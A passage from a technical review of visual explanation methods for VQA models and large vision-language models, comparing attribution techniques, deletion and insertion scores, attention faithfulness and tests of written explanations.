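This matters for the defence because VQA-HAT supplied the human maps in HINT's original VQA experiments. Reich and Schultz draw no firm conclusion from the failure, since they could not repair this dataset properly. Its photographs have annotations for only 80 kinds of object and none for attributes, so infusion could not correct a colour. The heat maps do not identify objects, so Reich and Schultz had to infer which ones were relevant using HINT's formula for importance scores. The questions also often call for common sense, so naming the right objects may not give a model enough to answer them. GQA suits the repair unusually well because a program generated its questions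 from the same annotations that infusion uses.

The original explanation of the gains on VQA-CP would still fail even if faulty labels hid a real benefit of human evidence. Faulty labels could explain why human cues did no better than random ones, but not why random cues raised accuracy by eight points or more. The regularisation account explains that increase.

The repair is also hard to use outside an experiment. It needs features that an engineer can read and edit, and ordinary detector vectors do not allow that. Reich estimates that a proper test on another dataset would need several hundred thousand unambiguous relevance labels and image annotations covering every relevant object. Someone would also have to check that a person who sees only those objects can answer the question.

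## Do the findings hold for large vision-language models?

Reich and Schultz could repair UpDn's input because it is a list of detected objects. Today's large vision-language models instead divide a picture into hundreds of patches, small squares that need not match any object, and generate an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

Xi, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention*, describe the usual design. A vision encoder turns the patches into vectors, a small connecting module converts these into the same format as word vectors, and a language model processes the picture and the question as one sequence. For an image I, a question q and an answer with tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the answer is

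p(y | I, q) = Π p(y_t | I, q, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

UpDn gives each candidate answer a single score to differentiate. Here every token has its own probability and its own gradient.

### Which tokens should the explanation cover?

Many of the tokens in an answer hardly depend on the picture. Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, give an example from LLaVA-1.5, an open model, which was asked who painted a picture and replied, "Yes, the painting was created by Leonardo da Vinci." Once the model has written the start of the name, it can finish the name almost as confidently from a completely blurred image. To find the tokens that do depend on the picture, Xing and colleagues compare each token's probability given the real image I and the blurred one Ĩ:

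LLR_t = log p(y_t | I, q, earlier tokens) − log p(y_t | Ĩ, q, earlier tokens)

Suppose a model writes "The bananas are green." If blurring lowers the probability of "green" from 0.9 to 0.2, the difference in log-probability is 1.5. If it lowers the probability of "bananas", a word already in the question, from 0.95 to 0.90, the difference is 0.05. Xing and colleagues keep the tokens whose difference is above a threshold and explain the sum of their log-probabilities. They leave out the first token of the answer because it often just sets the structure of the sentence. Compared with explaining the whole sentence, this selection improved four of six test scores, none by more than 0.05.

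On VQA questions, *WISH* (Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) feeds the model the annotated answer and explains that answer, whether or not the model would have given it. Its maps therefore have the same limitation as HINT's, in that they describe the correct answer even when the model preferred another.

They also found that image content can affect the words a model writes before the one that names it. When a model writes "a horse", the map for "a" already highlights the horse. A map for "horse" alone could miss some of that influence.

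### How image content spreads through the model

In UpDn, each region vector describes one box until the attention step averages the vectors. In a transformer, every layer mixes the vectors, so after several layers the vector at a banana patch can also carry information about the awning. A gradient taken at a late layer measures how the answer responds to that vector, which may differ from how it responds to the banana patch in the image.

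Some designs make the link to the picture even less direct. Cambrian combines four vision encoders, and LLaVA-OneVision cuts the image into crops at several resolutions. Xing and colleagues could not apply two of their comparison methods to Cambrian because some of its encoders are not transformers. Their own method avoids this problem by altering the image before any encoder receives it.

Words that the model has already written can carry image content too. In one example from *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an officer's cap was important to the answer, but direct attribution from the answer to the image ranked it 164th of 176 patches. The cap had mostly influenced the answer through words in the model's written reasoning, such as "wearing" and "badge". Following only the strongest route raised the cap to 51st, and adding up all the routes raised it to 2nd.

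Their method, VTRACE, estimates the direct contribution of every token to every later one from attention weights and the vectors those weights multiply. If Ŵ is the table of these direct contributions, the total over all routes is

R = γŴ + γ²Ŵ² + γ³Ŵ³ + … = (I − γŴ)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix and γ sets how much longer routes count. For example, suppose the cap contributes 0.05 to the answer directly, 0.5 to each of two intermediate words, and each of those words contributes 0.4 to the answer. With γ = 1, the total is 0.05 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.45, nine times the direct contribution. When Yuan and colleagues removed the indirect routes from their method, its scores on removal tests got clearly worse.

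An ordinary gradient captures part of the picture's influence through words the model has already written, because it passes back through the internal vectors at those words, but it holds the words themselves fixed. If the model writes "unripe" and then "green", the gradient for "green" leaves out the possibility that a different picture would have led the model to write "ripe". Yuan and colleagues' removal tests have the same limitation, since they measure the probability of the original response without having the model write a new one.

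### Adapting gradients to transformers

The most common adaptation comes from Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021). Later studies call it T-MM or Chefer-CAM. As Cui and Fan summarise it, the method combines gradients with attention weights and then accumulates the result across layers. In each layer, it multiplies every attention weight A by the gradient of the answer's score s with respect to that weight, sets negative products to zero, and averages over the layer's attention heads, which are parallel sets of attention weights:

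Ā = average over heads of max(0, A · ∂s/∂A),  R ← R + ĀR

R records how much each position has drawn on every other position so far. At the start, each position draws only on itself. Each layer then adds what a position takes from the others, including what those others gathered in earlier layers.

Suppose an attention head gives the awning a weight of 0.6 and the bananas 0.3, and the gradients for these weights are −1 and 2. The awning ranks first in the attention map. Multiplying each weight by its gradient gives −0.6 for the awning and 0.6 for the bananas. The method sets negative products to 0, so the bananas rank first in the gradient-weighted map. The method can therefore discount attention that doesn't help the answer, but it can't mark evidence against the answer.

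Grad-ECLIP is a gradient method for CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a caption, so there is again a single score to differentiate. LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP's vision encoder, but explaining the matching score does not show what the language model does with the encoder's output. Cui and Fan also report significant errors in Grad-ECLIP.

WISH uses gradients to estimate the effect of an intervention. Wahba and colleagues want to know how far a word's score would fall if a head could not attend to a set of patches P. Testing every head in turn would take too long, so they approximate the fall as

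Δ ≈ Σ Aⱼ(Gⱼ − Ḡ) / (1 − Σ Aⱼ), with both sums over the patches in P

Gⱼ is the gradient with respect to the attention weight Aⱼ, and Ḡ is the attention-weighted average of the gradients over everything the head attends to. Suppose a head puts 0.6 of its attention on the bananas, with a gradient of 2, and 0.4 on the question, with a gradient of 0.5. Then Ḡ is 1.4, and the estimate is 0.6 × (2 − 1.4) / 0.4 = 0.9. If the score is linear, this estimate is exact, because blocking the bananas sends all the attention to the question and the head's contribution drops from 1.4 to 0.5. In a real network, the estimate is only a local approximation.

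WISH builds its map from the heads with the highest estimates. For the word "sheep", it selected 71 of LLaVA-1.5's 1,024 heads. When Wahba and colleagues actually blocked the selected heads, word predictions worsened more than when they blocked heads chosen by five other criteria.

### Deletion and insertion scores

Xing and colleagues compared several methods using two tests. Deletion starts with the original image and replaces pixels with blurred ones, beginning with those ranked highest. Insertion starts with a blurred image and restores the original pixels in the same order. The answer's score is scaled to be 1 for the original image and 0 for the blurred one, and the result of each test is the area under the curve of this score as more pixels change. A good map has a small area for deletion and a large area for insertion.

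These are the results on MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 questions chosen so that answering them requires the picture. Iterated integrated attributions (IIA) extends integrated gradients to a network's internal layers.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5 deletion | LLaVA-1.5 insertion | LLaVA-OneVision deletion | LLaVA-OneVision insertion | Cambrian deletion | Cambrian insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.689 | 0.372 | 0.406 | 0.550 | 0.391 | 0.656 |
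| T-MM | 0.869 | 0.283 | 0.575 | 0.620 | – | – |
| IIA | 0.333 | 0.870 | 0.621 | 0.578 | – | – |
| Xing and colleagues | 0.292 | 0.953 | 0.317 | 0.870 | 0.334 | 0.860 |

The method in the last row has a built-in advantage because it optimises much the same quantities as the test measures. Xing and colleagues find each map by adjusting a mask until deleting the regions it marks worsens the answer and inserting them restores it.

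Inserting the top 30% of pixels into the blurred image gives the same picture as deleting the bottom 70% from the original. A map's insertion score therefore equals the deletion score of the reversed ranking, and a random ranking should have equal insertion and deletion scores on average. On LLaVA-1.5, both Grad-CAM and T-MM had higher deletion than insertion scores on all four datasets, so reversing their rankings would have worked better. IIA did well on LLaVA-1.5 but did worse than its reverse on three of the four datasets with LLaVA-OneVision, so a method's success on one model is weak evidence that it will work on another.

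These comparisons also leave out questions the models could answer without much help from the picture. Xing and colleagues kept only the questions on which the picture made a clear difference to every model, which were 34% to 47% of the questions in three of their datasets.

*AnswerMap* (2026) proposes an explanation that uses no gradients. It cuts the picture into eight rows and eight columns, shows the model one strip at a time, and asks whether the thing in question is there. The score for a cell is the probability of "yes" for its row times the probability for its column:

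Mᵢⱼ = pᵢ(row) × pⱼ(column)

This takes 16 runs of the model, compared with 65 for hiding each cell in turn, but it produces false highlights. If there are bananas in the top left and bottom right corners, the other two corners are highlighted as well.

The paper tests maps for Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model. The first test greys out a map's eight highest-scoring cells, an eighth of the picture, and counts how many correct answers change. The second checks whether the map is high at the place the model indicates when asked to point, with 0.5 as chance and 1 as perfect. TAM explains one generated word at a time, so the paper tests it under slightly different conditions.

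| Method | Match with the model's pointing | Answers changed, TextVQA (%) | Answers changed, GQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 0.82 | 53.4 | 22.4 |
| Occlusion | 0.65 | 48.8 | 18.2 |
| T-MM | 0.66 | 36.8 | 17.1 |
| TAM | 0.69 | 33.2 | 8.8 |
| Attention, best layer | 0.38 | 18.8 | 3.0 |
| Random | 0.49 | 8.2 | 4.5 |

T-MM clearly beat raw attention here, whereas the summed gradient did worse than raw attention in UpDn. On GQA, removing the cells with the most attention changed fewer answers than removing random cells. The paper attributes attention's poor results to sinks, positions that receive a lot of attention whatever the question. Multiplying by the gradient may filter out some of that attention.

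AnswerMap's lead in the deletion test is good evidence that it finds regions the answers need. The pointing test is weaker evidence, because a model can point to the bananas after guessing their colour from the question. The map has a similar limitation, because it records where the model recognises something when asked about one strip. The paper's claim that reliance on the image is "guaranteed by construction" applies to locations calculated from the map, not to the model's answer to the original question.

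Because AnswerMap needs only the probabilities of the first output token, it can also run on closed models. The paper shows examples from GPT-6-sol but gives no test scores for it. Gradient methods need the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use them on closed models.

Wahba and colleagues report a different ranking of methods. Their scores measure the fall in the answer's log-probability, so here a high deletion score and a low insertion score are good. The table covers two of their six models and 1,000 question-image pairs from VQA v2.

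| Method | Qwen3-VL-8B deletion | Qwen3-VL-8B insertion | GLM-4.6V deletion | GLM-4.6V insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.80 | 0.53 | 1.09 | 0.74 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.78 | 0.53 | 1.14 | 0.70 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.54 | 1.32 | 0.67 |
| Chefer-CAM | 0.65 | 0.48 | 1.26 | 0.62 |
| WISH | 0.92 | 0.40 | 1.11 | 0.72 |

On GLM-4.6V, Grad-CAM and Chefer-CAM beat attention on both measures, and they also beat WISH. On Qwen3-VL, attention had a better deletion score than Grad-CAM or Chefer-CAM. This result conflicts with *AnswerMap*, in which T-MM changed about twice as many TextVQA answers as attention on a smaller model from the same family. The two studies used different questions and implementations. They also measured different things, since an answer can lose a lot of probability without changing.

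Yuan and colleagues also tested HETA, a method based on second derivatives. On image patches from MMStar, HETA's deletion score was 0.463 (lower is better), compared with 0.384 for a form of layer-wise relevance propagation and 0.352 for VTRACE. None of these studies tests the plain summed gradient that HINT and SCR train. They show that adding gradients to an explanation can help, but no gradient method was reliably better than attention across models.

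### Attention maps and correct answers

Xi and colleagues tested how much the exact attention weights matter by replacing the attention scores in selected layers with random noise. When they did this in layers 1 to 27 of Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, accuracy rose from 86.5% to 87.5% on POPE, which asks whether an object is present, and from 65.8% to 66.5% on RealWorldQA. It fell from 63.3% to 62.9% on MathVista, which requires mathematical reasoning. In LLaVA-1.5, they replaced the scores only in layers 18 to 23, again with little effect.

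A map of those attention weights is therefore unlikely to show reliably what the answers depended on. But the models may still have used the picture in the experiment, because noisy weights still pass information from the patches to the rest of the model. Accuracy can also stay stable while individual answers change.

Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, studied three families of models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Over 3,090 examples, how concentrated a model's attention was had almost no correlation (0.001) with whether its answer was correct. Yet masking the 30% of patches that received the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 to 11.3 points. A sharply focused attention map therefore doesn't indicate that an answer is right, even though the model needs some of the patches it attends to.

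Attention does better in a model with a separate component for finding relevant regions. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) reports that masking the regions this component attends to most lowered accuracy on V* Bench from 83.8% to 36.5%, while masking the same number of random regions lowered it only to 77.7%. This difference is strong evidence that the model needs those regions, but the result concerns one component of one model.

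### Guessing and agreement with people

Large models still answer some questions while relying little on the picture. Xing and colleagues measured how often an answer's probability fell by less than 30% when they blurred the whole image. On MMVP, a set of 300 questions about visual details, this happened for 25.3% of LLaVA-1.5's answers, 16.3% of LLaVA-OneVision's and 3.3% of Cambrian's. MMVP and the other two benchmarks they used are meant to require the picture, so answers that rely little on it may well be more common on ordinary questions.

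They also judged 100 answers by hand and found some correct answers paired with irrelevant regions and some wrong answers paired with relevant ones. Sometimes the map explained the mistake. When asked for the colour of a flower's petals, LLaVA-OneVision gave the colour of the flower's centre, which the map highlighted. Using a larger language model did not significantly change which regions mattered (p = 0.121), but using a different vision encoder did (p = 0.0008).

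Xing and colleagues' maps for both LLaVA models had rank correlations of about −0.20 with the human maps in VQA-HAT, compared with about 0.25 for the older attention models that Das and colleagues tested. The minus sign may be misleading, because the printed formula gives important pixels low mask values, and Xing and colleagues do not mention reversing them when they describe the comparison. Whichever sign is correct, the comparison measures plausibility and provides little evidence about faithfulness.

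### Training large models with evidence scores

Yuan and colleagues also used VTRACE as a training signal for Qwen3-VL-4B. They started from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each question and training favours those that score above the group's average. Ordinary GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit, but they used attribution scores to set each token's credit.

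Average accuracy over eight benchmarks was 60.2% before this training, 64.0% with ordinary GRPO and 65.3% with VTRACE. VTRACE's largest gains over ordinary GRPO were about three points, on MMMU and MathVision, while accuracy on two other benchmarks fell slightly.

The scores come from the model itself, so this experiment does not test human evidence. It also compares VTRACE with equal credit for all tokens, so it does not show whether these particular scores mattered; concentrating credit on fewer tokens might help regardless of which tokens they were. Shuffling the scores among each answer's tokens would test this, as random cues did for HINT. The accuracy figures also do not show whether the trained model relies more on the picture. Measuring that would require a removal test before and after training.

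Two other recent training methods address parts of this problem. Berger and colleagues ruled out attention to the centre of the picture as one general cause of their gains, whereas a random-cue control would test many wrong targets. *Evidence-RL* directly rewards the model for depending on the relevant object. But because that training targets the result of hiding objects, a fair test would need to change the picture in a different way.

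### Written explanations

Large models can also explain their answers in words. A person can check such an explanation against the picture, but an explanation that describes the picture correctly may still misstate why the model gave its answer. For example, a model could answer "yellow" using only the question about the bananas' color, then use the picture to write a correct explanation that their skins are yellow.

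*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) measures the truth of an explanation with a score called Visual Fidelity. OpenAI's GPT-4o turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions and answers them from the picture. The score is the share of "yes" answers. In one example, a model wrongly says that a photo shows noon and cites shadows that indicate a high sun. The explanation scores 0.50 because some of its details are false.

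He and colleagues designed Visual Fidelity for people who cannot see the picture, such as blind users. They combined it with a second score, which measures how well the explanation rules out other answers. Participants who saw the combined score were 11.1 percentage points better at judging whether the model was right. However, the yellow-banana explanation would get a perfect Visual Fidelity score even though the model had guessed.

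*SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes cases of the opposite mismatch, in which a model's attention falls on the right region but its text gives the wrong attribute for it. A map and a written explanation of the same answer can therefore disagree, and neither is automatically more faithful.

In *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) test written explanations by editing the picture. They ask a vision-language model for an answer and a reason, and a language model picks out the visual features the reason mentions. An image editor then changes one of these features, for example by turning a yellow traffic light green, and leaves the rest of the scene alone. The editor sometimes replaces an object, but its instructions favour changing the object's attributes. The vision-language model then answers the same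 question about the edited picture.

A language model grades the new answer and the new explanation, giving each a mark of 0 or 1. The prediction mark is 1 if the new answer fits the edit, and the explanation mark is 1 if the new explanation reflects the edit. A feature's score is the product of the two, so it is 1 only if both marks are 1. The averages below are over 120 examples from OK-VQA.

| Model | Answer fits the edit | Explanation reflects the edit | Both |
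|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL-7B | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| InternVL3-14B | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision-11B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

These models are from 2024 and 2025, so the scores may not describe current ones, but the method should stay useful for longer. An edited photograph looks much more like the model's usual input than one with grey squares, which reduces a basic problem with removal tests. The test also changes a feature named in the explanation to check whether it affects the answer, which Visual Fidelity does not check.

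The explanation mark is less useful for this purpose because a model that describes the edited picture accurately will mention the green light whether or not the light affected its answer. The scores also depend heavily on the language model that plans the edits and judges the results. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.67 with Gemini 2.5 Pro in that role and 0.56 with Qwen3-235B. That difference is about as large as Gemini's lead over the next model in the table.

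The edits can be too broad. One sample instruction that Ding and colleagues give to the planning model turns a male firefighter into a woman and swaps the fire hose for a cello. If the answer changes, the test doesn't show which edit was responsible. The test also changes only features that the explanation mentions. Suppose a model uses both the bananas and the green awning to answer "green" but mentions only the bananas. Turning the bananas yellow may change the answer, and the explanation would then pass even though it omits the awning.
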